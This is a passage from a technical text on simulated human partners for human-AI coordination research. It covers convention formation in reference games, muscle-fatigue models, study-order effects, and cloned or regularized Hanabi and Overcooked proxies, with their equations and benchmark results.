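Much of what people learn about a partner is conventions. Suppose two people must repeatedly choose between two equally good options at the same time, without talking, and score only if they match. If both choose at random until they match and then stay with that option, they have a 0.5 chance of matching on the first try and about a 0.97 chance of having matched by the fifth. (If both always switch after a mismatch, they swap options each time and never match.) A pair is equally likely to settle on either option, so a hundred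 pairs would split about evenly between the two.

As in the earlier Coordination Ring example, a static proxy cloned from all hundred pairs would choose at random every time, so no partner could establish a convention with it, however long they played.

Psychologists have studied how conventions form by having two people talk about unfamiliar shapes. In the standard experiment, from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), two students sat on opposite sides of a screen. Each had the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. Eight pairs each did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in a new order each time.

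Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 by the sixth. One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". The number of times the director spoke per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Most of the drop came between the first and second trials.

The matcher helped create these names by asking questions, suggesting alternatives or accepting a description. The matcher accepted the director's description without further discussion in 18% of cases on the first trial and 84% on the sixth. A systematic review of similar experiments, *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, also explains that words and turns fall because partners negotiate on the first trial and can then rely on what they have agreed.

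A detail of the 1986 results supports this account. As a pair worked through the 12 cards, fewer figures remained, so a shorter description should have been enough to pick out the next one. On the first trial, directors used 4.6 fewer words for each successive card, but by the sixth trial they used only 0.4 fewer. By then the pair had a name for each figure and used it however many cards were left.

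Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment over text chat and analyzed 83 pairs. Different pairs settled on increasingly different names for the same figure, while each pair's names became more stable. The names weren't entirely arbitrary, since 57% of the words in the final descriptions had already appeared in the first ones, and words that a director had initially used for only one figure were the most likely to remain.

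The matcher's responses affected how quickly descriptions became shorter. In the first block of 12 trials, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, compared with 4% in the last. When a matcher picked the wrong figure, the director shortened the next description of that figure less than after a correct choice. The mistake did not have this effect on the next trial, which involved a different figure. General practice at describing shapes would not explain this difference, so directors were keeping track of what their partner had understood about each figure.

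*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) expresses the speaker's side of such a game as a probability distribution,

$$S(u \mid C, T, c),$$

where $u$ is what the speaker says, $C$ is the set of images, $c$ is the target and $T$ is the record of all earlier trials, including the partner's guesses. Without $T$, the speaker would be a static proxy. It could give a perfectly good 41-word description of a figure, and it would give one just as long on the sixth trial.

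### When the partner changes

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's original experiment kept each pair together, so partners gained practice and knowledge of each other at the same time. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, separated the two by having directors do six trials with one matcher and then six with another, using the same figures. In one condition, the second matcher had spent the first half in another room doing an unrelated task. The average number of words per figure in that condition was as follows.

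| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matcher | 40.7 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Second matcher | 30.4 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Directors shortened their descriptions by 32.5 words with the first matcher, then lengthened them by 22.2 words when the new matcher arrived. The remaining saving of 10.3 words, about a third of the initial reduction, is the benefit of practice. This benefit was brief, because by the second trial directors used almost the same number of words with both matchers. Only eight groups of three took part in this condition, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

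The 22.2 words also partly reflect the new matcher's lack of practice. Another condition gives some idea of the size of this effect. In it, the second matcher had sat silently beside the director throughout the first half, seeing the figures and hearing the conversation. Descriptions rose only from 8.8 words to 15.4 at the swap. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark expected any loss of efficiency in this condition to come from the new matcher's lack of practice, since the director and new matcher already shared names for the figures.

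The directors' beliefs about their partner also mattered. Some matchers had watched the first half on a video monitor in the next room, with the same view of the figures as those who sat beside the director. Directors knew this, yet they doubled the length of their descriptions, from 11.3 to 22.6 words. So a convention may depend on whether a person believes the partner shares it, as well as on what the partner knows. An agent that has studied recordings of someone's earlier games could face the same obstacle.

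People carry some conventions from one partner to the next. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, put 92 people into 23 groups of four, and each person played with the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter as each pair played and longer again at each swap, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than for the one before. People seemed to think the rest of the group would probably understand a name that had worked with several partners.

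Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that practice could also explain the shorter first descriptions. Their best evidence against this explanation is that members of a group came to use similar names, while different groups settled on different ones. People who had only become better at describing shapes would have had no reason to converge on their own group's names.

Researchers can also separate practice from convention by keeping the same partners and changing the figures. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs described some figures repeatedly and others only once. Practice should help with both, while an agreed name should help mainly with the figure it refers to. Pairs became faster overall, but significantly more so for the repeated figures.

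These experiments used words, but Overcooked players usually can't talk. Conventions about movement may form more slowly, because a player has to infer them from the partner's actions. The results still suggest that, in a series of games, a more realistic proxy should keep what it has learned from one round to the next and give up much of it when a new partner arrives.

### Separating the task from the convention

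An agent that separates partner-specific behavior from the rest can adapt without relearning the whole game. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) distinguish *rule-dependent* behavior, which the task requires with any partner, from *convention-dependent* behavior, which is one of several equally good solutions. In Overcooked, putting three onions in the pot is rule-dependent, while walking clockwise is convention-dependent.

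They illustrate the difference with a simple game. Two players see the same situation and each choose one of four levers without talking. They score a point if both choose the same good lever. If only one lever is good, the rules determine what to do, but if two are good, the players need a convention to settle on the same one.

Shih and colleagues built an agent with one neural network for the task and a separate one for each partner. In state $s$, the agent's policy with partner $i$ is

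$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g^t(a \mid s)\, g^p_i(a \mid z).$$

Here $g^t$ is the task network's probability for action $a$, $g^p_i$ is the partner network's probability, $z$ is a summary of the situation that the task network passes on, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the task network gives the two good levers a probability of 0.5 each and the others zero, and the partner network gives one good lever nine times the probability of the other. The agent then chooses these two levers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the task network gives a single good lever a probability of 1, the agent chooses that lever regardless of the partner.

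This works only if the task network doesn't absorb one partner's habits. The researchers therefore add a penalty during training,

$$D(s) = \sum_a \left| g^t(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s) \right|,$$

which keeps the task network close to the agent's average behavior across its $n$ training partners. Where every partner requires the same action, the average concentrates on that action. Where partners have different conventions, the average spreads over the possible solutions, which tells the agent what to try with someone new. To work with a new partner, the agent keeps its task network and starts a fresh partner network, then trains both.

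Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They had 23 pairs play the lever game online in separate rooms. Each pair had five tries at three situations, then moved on to three new ones. Two of the new situations had two good levers each. One had the same good levers as an earlier situation, and the other had a new combination. On the first try, pairs matched much more often in the situation with the familiar levers. This advantage couldn't have come from the rules, since both situations offered two equally good choices.

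In the simulations, the agent adapted to new partners faster than agents without the penalty in the lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. But the simulated partners kept their conventions, so only the agent adapted. In the experiment with people, both partners could change. An agent that has learned to wait for its partner's convention may do worse with a person who is waiting for the agent's.

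### Fatigue

Practice and conventions usually improve a team's results over a session, while fatigue tends to make them worse. Researchers can measure physical fatigue by tracking heart rate or oxygen consumption, or by asking people to rate their effort on a questionnaire. In virtual reality, people often hold their arms in the air to press virtual buttons, and their shoulders tire quickly. Designers therefore have a practical reason to build simulated users that can predict fatigue.

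A common model, the three-compartment controller, divides a muscle's capacity into three fractions that add up to one: resting ($M_R$), active ($M_A$) and fatigued ($M_F$). Resting muscle becomes active when the task demands force. Active muscle gradually becomes fatigued, and fatigued muscle gradually recovers and returns to rest. In equations,

$$\frac{dM_A}{dt} = C(t) - F M_A, \qquad \frac{dM_F}{dt} = F M_A - R M_F, \qquad \frac{dM_R}{dt} = R M_F - C(t).$$

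$F$ is the rate of fatigue and $R$ the rate of recovery. $C(t)$ is the rate at which the body activates resting muscle. It is positive when the task needs more force than the active muscle provides and negative when it needs less. A later version, 3CC-r, multiplies $R$ by a factor $r$ during rest, because muscles recover faster when they aren't working.

Suppose a person holds up a panel while a robot fastens it, and this takes a constant fraction $L$ of the person's strength. While enough rested muscle remains, $M_A$ stays equal to $L$, and starting from a fresh muscle the fatigued fraction is

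$$M_F(t) = \frac{F L}{R}\left(1 - e^{-Rt}\right).$$

The person can no longer hold the panel when their unfatigued capacity, $1 - M_F$, falls below $L$. With illustrative round values of $F = 0.01$ and $R = 0.001$ per second, a person working at 30% of their strength lasts about 4.4 minutes. If the robot carries half the weight, they last about 14 minutes, more than three times as long. Below about 9% of their strength, they could in theory hold on indefinitely. In the newer version of the model, with $r = 15$, half of the fatigue disappears in about 46 seconds of rest, compared with almost 12 minutes without the multiplier.

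A static proxy cloned from a person's first minute of holding a panel would hold it forever. In a test with this proxy, a robot that takes ten minutes and carries none of the weight could score as well as one that carries half, even though it would fail with a person, who would tire.

Voleti and Poullis (2026), in *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models*, used 3CC-r in a simulated user. Its arm had 32 muscles and learned to press virtual buttons through reinforcement learning. A second program moved three buttons around a panel, had the arm press them in sequence and searched for the layout that caused the least fatigue. The researchers then had people try this layout, a simple centered layout and one found by another optimization method. People felt least tired with the chosen layout, and simulated fatigue followed the same pattern across the three layouts as their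 reports.

This is good evidence that a simulated user can predict which of a few layouts is more tiring, but the simulated user doesn't itself get tired. The program records muscle activity and calculates fatigue from it afterward, so a tired arm apparently moves the same way as a fresh one. The arm is also a generic model that the researchers didn't fit to any particular person.

Fatigue can influence a simulated user's behavior more directly if it is part of the training reward. *Simulating Interaction Movements via Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes an earlier simulated arm whose reward included effort estimated by the three-compartment controller. The movements it learned were faster and more comfortable than those of an arm penalized for the total force at its joints. Learning to avoid effort is still different from slowing down or making more mistakes after 20 minutes.

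The cloned proxy from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study does not model fatigue. Its features describe the kitchen and the players, but not how long a person has been playing. Adding muscle fatigue would probably not help much, since pressing keys for a few minutes takes little strength. Boredom and loss of concentration are more likely in Overcooked. A modeler could represent them with a variable that rises during play, falls during breaks and increases the chance of idling or making a mistake. The rates would have to come from long recordings of real sessions, not from values for shoulder muscles.

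Mental fatigue could also affect people who teach an agent by praising or correcting it. If a teacher gives less feedback toward the end of a session, they may be tired, or the agent may be making fewer mistakes. An agent that treats silence as approval would take a tired teacher's silence to mean that its mistakes were correct. One way to tell these two explanations apart is to have the agent deliberately repeat an early mistake late in the session, since an attentive teacher should still correct it.

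### When learning and fatigue cancel out

If people improve through practice while getting tired, their average score may hardly change. Suppose a person starts at 80 points, and by round $k$ learning has added $20(1 - 0.7^{k-1})$ points and fatigue has removed $2.4(k-1)$.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from learning | 0 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
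| Loss from fatigue | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Score | 80.0 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 81.6 |

By round 8, the person has gained more than 18 points from learning and lost almost 17 to fatigue, but the average score is about 83.7 in the first four rounds and 83.8 in the last four. A researcher who compared the two halves would conclude that nothing had changed, and a static proxy that always scored 83.7 would seem excellent. By round 20 of a longer session, learning would have almost stopped and the person's score would have fallen to about 54, far below the proxy's.

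A break can separate the effects of learning and fatigue, because rest removes fatigue but leaves most of what the person has learned. In this example, the person would score about 80 in round 9 without a break and about 99 after a complete rest. If there is no break, researchers could look at measures that learning and fatigue affect differently, such as reaction times or idle moments, or ask people how tired they feel.

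The flat totals in the CoGrid study could in principle hide this kind of cancellation. Human pairs improved over the same number of rounds, so 20 rounds of Overcooked are not tiring enough to wipe out all learning. But working with an agent that can do most of the job might be more boring than working with another person, and the total number of soups can't rule that out.

### What randomizing the order fixes

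A participant who plays with several agents is a beginner with the first and more practiced, and perhaps more tired, by the last. If every participant played with the agents in the same order, these changes would look like differences between the agents. Researchers usually avoid this by randomizing the order.

Suppose agent $a$ scores $\mu_a + h_k$ on average when it comes in position $k$, where $h_k$ is the combined effect of practice and fatigue. With random orders, every agent has the same expected $h_k$, so it cancels out when researchers compare two agents. In any one study, though, the cancellation is only approximate. With 80 participants and nine agents, as in the GAMMA study, each agent comes first for about nine people on average, but chance could easily make that five or thirteen. Researchers can correct for position more reliably by having each agent appear equally often in each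 position, or by including position in their statistical analysis.

Randomizing does not help when practice benefits some agents more than others. Suppose a rigid agent scores 60 with beginners and 100 with practiced players, while a flexible one scores 85 and 90. If people are beginners for half the rounds in a session, the flexible agent averages 87.5 and the rigid one 80. If they are beginners for only a quarter of the rounds in a longer session, the rigid agent averages 90 and the flexible one 88.75. Both comparisons are fair, but the length of the session determines which agent scores higher. Reporting scores separately for early and late rounds would show how the ranking changes with practice.

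A random order also can't show what people would learn about an agent over time if they meet each one only briefly. In the earlier equation, $m$ stays at 1 however long the session lasts, so the study leaves out the gain $c(m)$. Its results therefore don't reflect how much better people do with some agents as they get to know them, including rigid agents whose faults people learn to work around.

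People may also carry habits from one agent to the next. Someone who has just learned to stay out of a stubborn agent's way may keep stepping aside for a flexible one, so that both hesitate. Randomizing the order of the agents spreads this effect over all of them but cannot remove it. Each agent's score then depends partly on which other agents are in the study, and adding several stubborn agents could change how well a flexible one does.

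Giving each person only one agent avoids this but requires more participants. Carroll and colleagues used this design in 2019, with everyone playing the five kitchens in the same order. The fixed order doesn't affect their comparisons between agents in the same kitchen, because all the groups had played equally long by then. Comparisons between kitchens are less reliable, because players were more practiced, and possibly more tired, in the later ones.

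## Proxies that react within a game but do not learn between games

A history-reading proxy has frozen parameters, but its actions depend on what has happened so far in the game. It can respond to a partner's habits, but it retains no information about them after the game ends.

### What a memory of the game adds

In the earlier Coordination Ring example, a clone without memory picked a direction at random each time, even though the recorded players always kept to their own direction. A clone that can see its own earlier moves picks its first direction at random and then sticks with it.

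More generally, suppose $n$ people with policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ contributed equally to the recordings, and let $\tau_t$ be the history of the game up to time $t$. The model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid \tau_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(i \mid \tau_t)\, \pi_i(a \mid \tau_t),$$

where $p(i \mid \tau_t)$ is the probability that the player is person $i$, given the moves so far. Everyone is equally likely at the start, and the probabilities shift as the game goes on. Over a whole round, this ideal model acts like one person drawn at random from the group, so it has no averaging error. The agent that copies its partner's last choice would average 9.5 matches out of ten with this model, as it does with real members of the group.

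The model can also learn reactions. If the recorded players stopped giving a certain signal after a partner had ignored it, the model can do the same, provided the recordings contain enough such cases. It must also sample from its probabilities, because if it always takes the most probable action, it starts every game as the most common type of player. The history is empty again at the start of the next game, so each $p(i \mid \tau_t)$ returns to $1/n$.

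### Hanabi and its recordings

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built history-reading proxies for Hanabi, a card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each color from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25.

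On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one color or rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. Because hints are scarce, experienced players give them extra meanings. For example, players often use a color hint to mean "play this card now", even though the hint doesn't reveal the card's rank.

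The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They split each game into one record per player and trained a recurrent network to predict the player's next action. The network carries a summary of earlier events from turn to turn.

These clones were fragile. The two-player clones averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves, but lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones lost all their lives in 76% and 66% of games.

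### Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play

To make the clones more reliable, Dizdarević and colleagues trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{IPPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\big).$$

The first term comes from independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a version of PPO in which each player learns separately, and it pushes the policy $\pi_\theta$ toward higher scores. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original clone $\pi_{BC}$:

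$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_{BC}(a \mid \tau_t) \log \frac{\pi_{BC}(a \mid \tau_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tau_t)}.$$

If the clone takes an action with probability 0.5 and the new policy cuts this to 0.05, the action adds about 1.15 to the sum. Cutting a rare action from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.023. The policy can therefore drop rare blunders with little penalty, but it incurs a large one for abandoning a common human move.

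The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between scoring points and staying close to the clone. At 0, training is ordinary self-play starting from a clone, while at 1 points have no effect and the best policy is the clone itself. The four finished proxies used weights of 0.3 and 0.2 for two players and 0.1 and 0.15 for three.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained eight two-player agents from one clone, changing only $\lambda$. The table gives results for six of them. The last two columns are counts out of 5,000 self-play games.

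| $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games | Games with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of moves. With no penalty, the agent lost about half of this accuracy. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than the clone did, but it played poorly with the clone, so it had replaced human conventions with its own. With a very large penalty, it kept the human conventions but also some of the clone's blunders. Penalty weights around 0.2 gave most of the benefits of both settings.

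### How closely the proxies resemble people

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the finished proxies in three main ways, first by pairing them with the original clones. A three-player clone that averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself reached 18.92 with two proxies as teammates. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty rose only from 3.99 to 6.93.

They then tested how well the proxies predicted moves in games left out of training. Both two-player proxies were right 63% of the time, compared with an average of 67% for the clones. The three-player proxies were right 43% and 44% of the time, compared with 51% for the clones. Hanabi often allows several reasonable moves, and in the two-player game the human move was among a proxy's two most likely choices 82% of the time.

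Finally, they compared two measures of playing style. In the two-player recordings, people knew on average 44% of the color and rank information about the cards they played, compared with 43% and 44% for the proxies. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. The three-player figures were also within three percentage points of each other. The researchers also reviewed every move in one two-player game and judged that 88% followed the players' conventions.

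These checks provide limited evidence. The proxies' good results with the clones are partly due to their training, which started from those clones and penalized moving away from them. Style averages can match even when individual decisions differ. The prediction test uses games between people, so it doesn't measure how a proxy responds to an AI agent's strange moves.

No live players took part in the validation. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate test of the proxies requires games with people, which they leave to future work. Their results show that the proxies play much like the recorded people when their partners also play like those people. It remains untested whether an agent would get the same score with people as with the proxies.

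### Scores of the first agents

The researchers keep the proxies on a server so that nobody can train an agent directly on them. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. They may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games that the researchers released. The first results follow, with a dash where there was no result.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Median | Three players: mean | Median |
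|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Self-play with human penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
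| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Proxies with each other* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning and Other-Play use no human data. The first level of off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had moved at random, so the agent takes hints only literally. Each later level assumes that the partner played like the level before. Other-Play prevents agents from settling on conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, such as treating red differently from blue. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, and its scores do not show what current models can do.

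Many agents either coordinated well or lost all their points. For example, Other-Play's two-player median was 19, but games with very low scores pulled its mean down to 13.91.

The results also illustrate why predicting moves is a poor test of a partner. Among the two-player agents, the clone trained on the released games had the lowest prediction loss (0.86) and the lowest score. The best response to a clone had a loss of 10.82 but scored 19.41.

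A best response trained with a clone of the entire dataset averaged 22.59 with the two-player proxies, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other. As with cloned partners in Overcooked, some of that score may come from training with a partner that resembled the proxies, which started as clones of the same recordings.

### Whether frozen parameters mean fixed behavior

Dizdarević and colleagues write that fixed parameters "do not imply static behaviour", because the proxies take their partner's earlier actions into account. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the proxies "maintain fixed behaviour during testing" and that only the agent adapts. Both statements can be true because the proxies react within a game but do not learn between games.

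Within a game, the proxy's actions depend on the history $\tau_t$, so two partners who play differently can get different responses to the same cards. The proxy carries nothing over between games, so its policy $\pi_k$ in game $k$ never changes ($\pi_1 = \pi_2 = \ldots = \pi_{1000}$), and an agent that doesn't learn has the same expected score in each game. A run of 1,000 games therefore amounts to 1,000 first meetings, which suits a challenge about working with unfamiliar partners but cannot show how a partnership develops.

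Suppose an agent uses color hints to mark cards that are safe to discard, but its partner takes them as requests to play. A static proxy would keep playing the hinted cards until the team had lost all three lives. A proxy that reads the current game's history might work out what the hints mean after losing two lives, but it would start each new game without that knowledge and lose two more. Over ten games it would lose 20 lives, while a person who remembered the agent would lose only the two in the first game.

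The actual proxies might not recognize that a partner is using a different convention. Dizdarević and colleagues expect a proxy that sees an unexpected action to allow for this possibility from then on, but they do not test this directly. The recordings may contain few examples of such adjustments, and self-play adds little because the partner is always a copy of the proxy. A direct test would pair the proxies with an agent that consistently uses one unusual hint, then compare how often they misread the hint early and late in a game.

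People don't always adjust quickly either. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analyzed 2,040 two-player Hanabi games between 228 people and three AI agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about what the person should do, and the third, Outer, did not. Based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, the cards people played had a similar average chance of failing with all three agents, between 38% and 41%. The actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% with one of the first two agents to 34.4% with Outer.

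So people seem to have taken similar risks with Outer even though its hints justified them less. The median participant played only two games, and the AI type changed at random from game to game, so most had little chance to learn. A proxy that keeps to its own convention may be fairly realistic for a first meeting.

### One community's conventions

All the recordings used to train the proxies come from a community that publishes and teaches a shared system, the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the system is a collection of techniques, which players combine differently depending on their skill. A proxy could therefore learn to recognize which techniques its partner uses, but it has much less basis for recognizing a partner who has never heard of the system.

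The recordings are also mostly of games that went well. Two-player games averaged 23.09 points, and the lowest score was 1. Losing all three lives gives a score of zero, so the data contain no games that ended this way. Misunderstandings between partners would be most common in those games.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much players from this community rely on shared meanings. For each card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. In the 1,858 released two-player games, players failed 27.6 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. In a separate sample from the same website, the difference was 26.2 points.

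One technique, the finesse, shows how specialized this knowledge can be. A player hints at one card to tell the partner to play a different card, which no hint has pointed to. In the separate sample, people made 193 plays that fit this pattern. Based only on the literal information in the hints, the chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Off-belief learning agents, including the level that topped the two-player results, rarely made such plays, but they shared many of the community's more common conventions, which may help explain their high scores with the proxies.

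Fukushima and Puphal also found that clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with these agents but lost those specific to people. If the challenge's proxies have the same fault, they may be easier partners for AI agents than the people they imitate. The researchers caution that their estimates describe taught rather than typical play, and Fukushima and colleagues likewise note that games from hanab.live are not a sample of casual play.

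Researchers also can't use the released games to study how partnerships develop, because the data don't identify players. In the separate sample, 95 pairs played 425 games, an average of more than four each, so some players had met before. A model trained on one game at a time cannot connect a pair's first game with its fourth, so it can only treat what they have learned as a difference between players.

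### Human-regularized search, tested with people

An earlier Hanabi project used a similar idea to build agents and did test them with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from about 240,000 two-player games on another website, BoardGameArena. They kept every game from a certain period regardless of score, and the average score was 15.88.

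One concern is that an agent training with a clone may invent new conventions, to which the clone's response is "not well defined". Such conventions can confuse real people.

Their remedy combines the clone with search, in which a program simulates many continuations of the game to estimate the value $Q(\tau_t, a)$ of each action. It then chooses actions with probability

$$P(a) \propto \pi_{BC}(a \mid \tau_t)\, \exp\!\left[\frac{Q(\tau_t, a)}{\lambda}\right].$$

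A larger $\lambda$ keeps the choice closer to human play, as in the penalty above. Suppose the clone gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and search scores the less common move 2 points higher. The program then chooses that move about 65% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 23% of the time at $\lambda = 10$.

Hu and colleagues used this idea in three steps. First, they generated games with several values of $\lambda$ and trained a stronger partner model on them. Second, they trained an agent as a best response to this model, with a small pull toward human moves. Third, they added search around the agent's own policy during play. They compared the full method, piKL3, with an ordinary best response to a clone.

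In the first experiment, 56 testers of varying skill each played with both agents and with a human expert, without knowing which was which. They averaged 17.18 points with piKL3, 16.73 with the ordinary best response and 14.54 with the experts. The difference between the two agents was not significant. The human experts averaged 23.14 with the 14 testers who were also experts but only 9.12 with the 17 beginners, which again shows how much scores depend on shared conventions.

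The ordinary best response averaged 23.19 with the clone it trained with and about 6.5 points less with people. The clone used the history of each game, as the challenge's proxies do, but the gap in scores was still large.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 with the ordinary best response over 111. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097).

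Both agents did better here than in single games with expert testers, where they had averaged 19.29 and 16.93. This may be partly because the experts could learn an agent's habits over ten games. But the two groups were recruited separately, and the experts in the second experiment knew their partner was an AI and earned money for every point. Hu and colleagues report only averages over all the games, so readers can't separate these explanations. Scores for each expert's first and tenth game with an agent would help. Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could adapt to each person over repeated games.

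### When the agent learns between games

In another line of work, the agent carries information from one game to the next while its simulated partner stays fixed. Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, trained such agents on the 2019 Overcooked recordings, without using the game's score. Their model describes each partner $y$ by a short list of numbers, $\phi_y$, and computes the probability of an action as

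$$\pi(a \mid s, y) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\big[\phi_y\, G(s)\big]_a\Big),$$

where $G(s)$ is a matrix that a neural network computes from the state of the kitchen, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a new partner, the agent keeps the network for $G$ and adjusts only $\phi_y$ to predict that partner's recorded actions. Because $\phi_y$ is short, a little data is enough. The method assumes that people's strategies vary in only a few ways, so it could fail with a partner whose style lies outside that range.

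Shih and colleagues first tested the agent with cloned partners in the five standard kitchens. Its average score rose from 21 before adapting to 24 afterward, each with a margin of about 2. The clones couldn't learn, so they couldn't have caused the increase. This ability to isolate what the agent has learned is one advantage of a fixed proxy. Every method scored low, which the researchers attribute to the clones' trouble with unfamiliar situations.

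Fifty people then played 40-second games in Counter Circuit with this agent and four others that adapted in different ways. Each person played twice with each agent, which updated itself between the two games. In the second game, teams with the new agent averaged 26 points (±2), significantly more than teams with any of the other four. The paper gives the first-game scores only in a chart.

Any improvement from the first game to the second would combine the effects of the agent's update and the person's practice. Testing people over the same two games with an agent that did not update would show how much they improve from practice alone.

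## Proxies sorted by skill

Researchers can reduce averaging error before training starts by sorting the recorded players by skill and fitting a model to each group. This requires a reliable measure of skill and a very large number of recordings. Overcooked has neither, so most of the evidence comes from chess.

### Why a mixed model fits nobody

Suppose a clone without memory learns from equal amounts of play by an expert and a beginner. To serve a soup, a player must choose to fetch a dish, then to collect the soup, then to carry it to the counter. The expert makes each of these three choices correctly with probability 0.9 and the beginner with probability 0.2, so the clone learns the average, 0.55.

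| Player | Right choice, each time | Three right choices in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Beginner | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Average of the two people | 0.55 | 0.369 |
| Clone | 0.55 | 0.166 |

The clone matches the two people's average on each choice, but it gets through all three less than half as often as they do on average.

An agent that trains with this clone learns to rely too little on experts. Suppose leaving a soup to the partner earns 20 points if all three choices are right and nothing otherwise, while serving it alone is worth only 6 points because of the time the agent loses. Leaving the soup is then worth an average of about 14.6 points with the expert, 0.2 with the beginner and 3.3 with the clone. The agent therefore learns to serve every soup itself, which suits the beginner but loses 8.6 points per soup with the expert.

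Averaging can also make a proxy too good. If two players each make the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise one makes mistake X and the other makes mistake Y, the averaged probabilities are 0.4 for the best move and 0.3 for each mistake. A proxy that always takes its most probable action will never make a mistake here, although both players usually do. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) cites a case of this kind, in which a chess model played better than the humans whose games it had learned from when it strongly favored its most probable moves.

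### Who gets into the recordings

The 2019 Overcooked recordings cover a narrower range of skill than that of everyone who played. Carroll and colleagues dropped pairs whose score over about 1,200 timesteps fell below a cut-off: 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring, 160 in Forced Coordination and 180 in Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, a pair had to deliver at least eleven soups to be kept.

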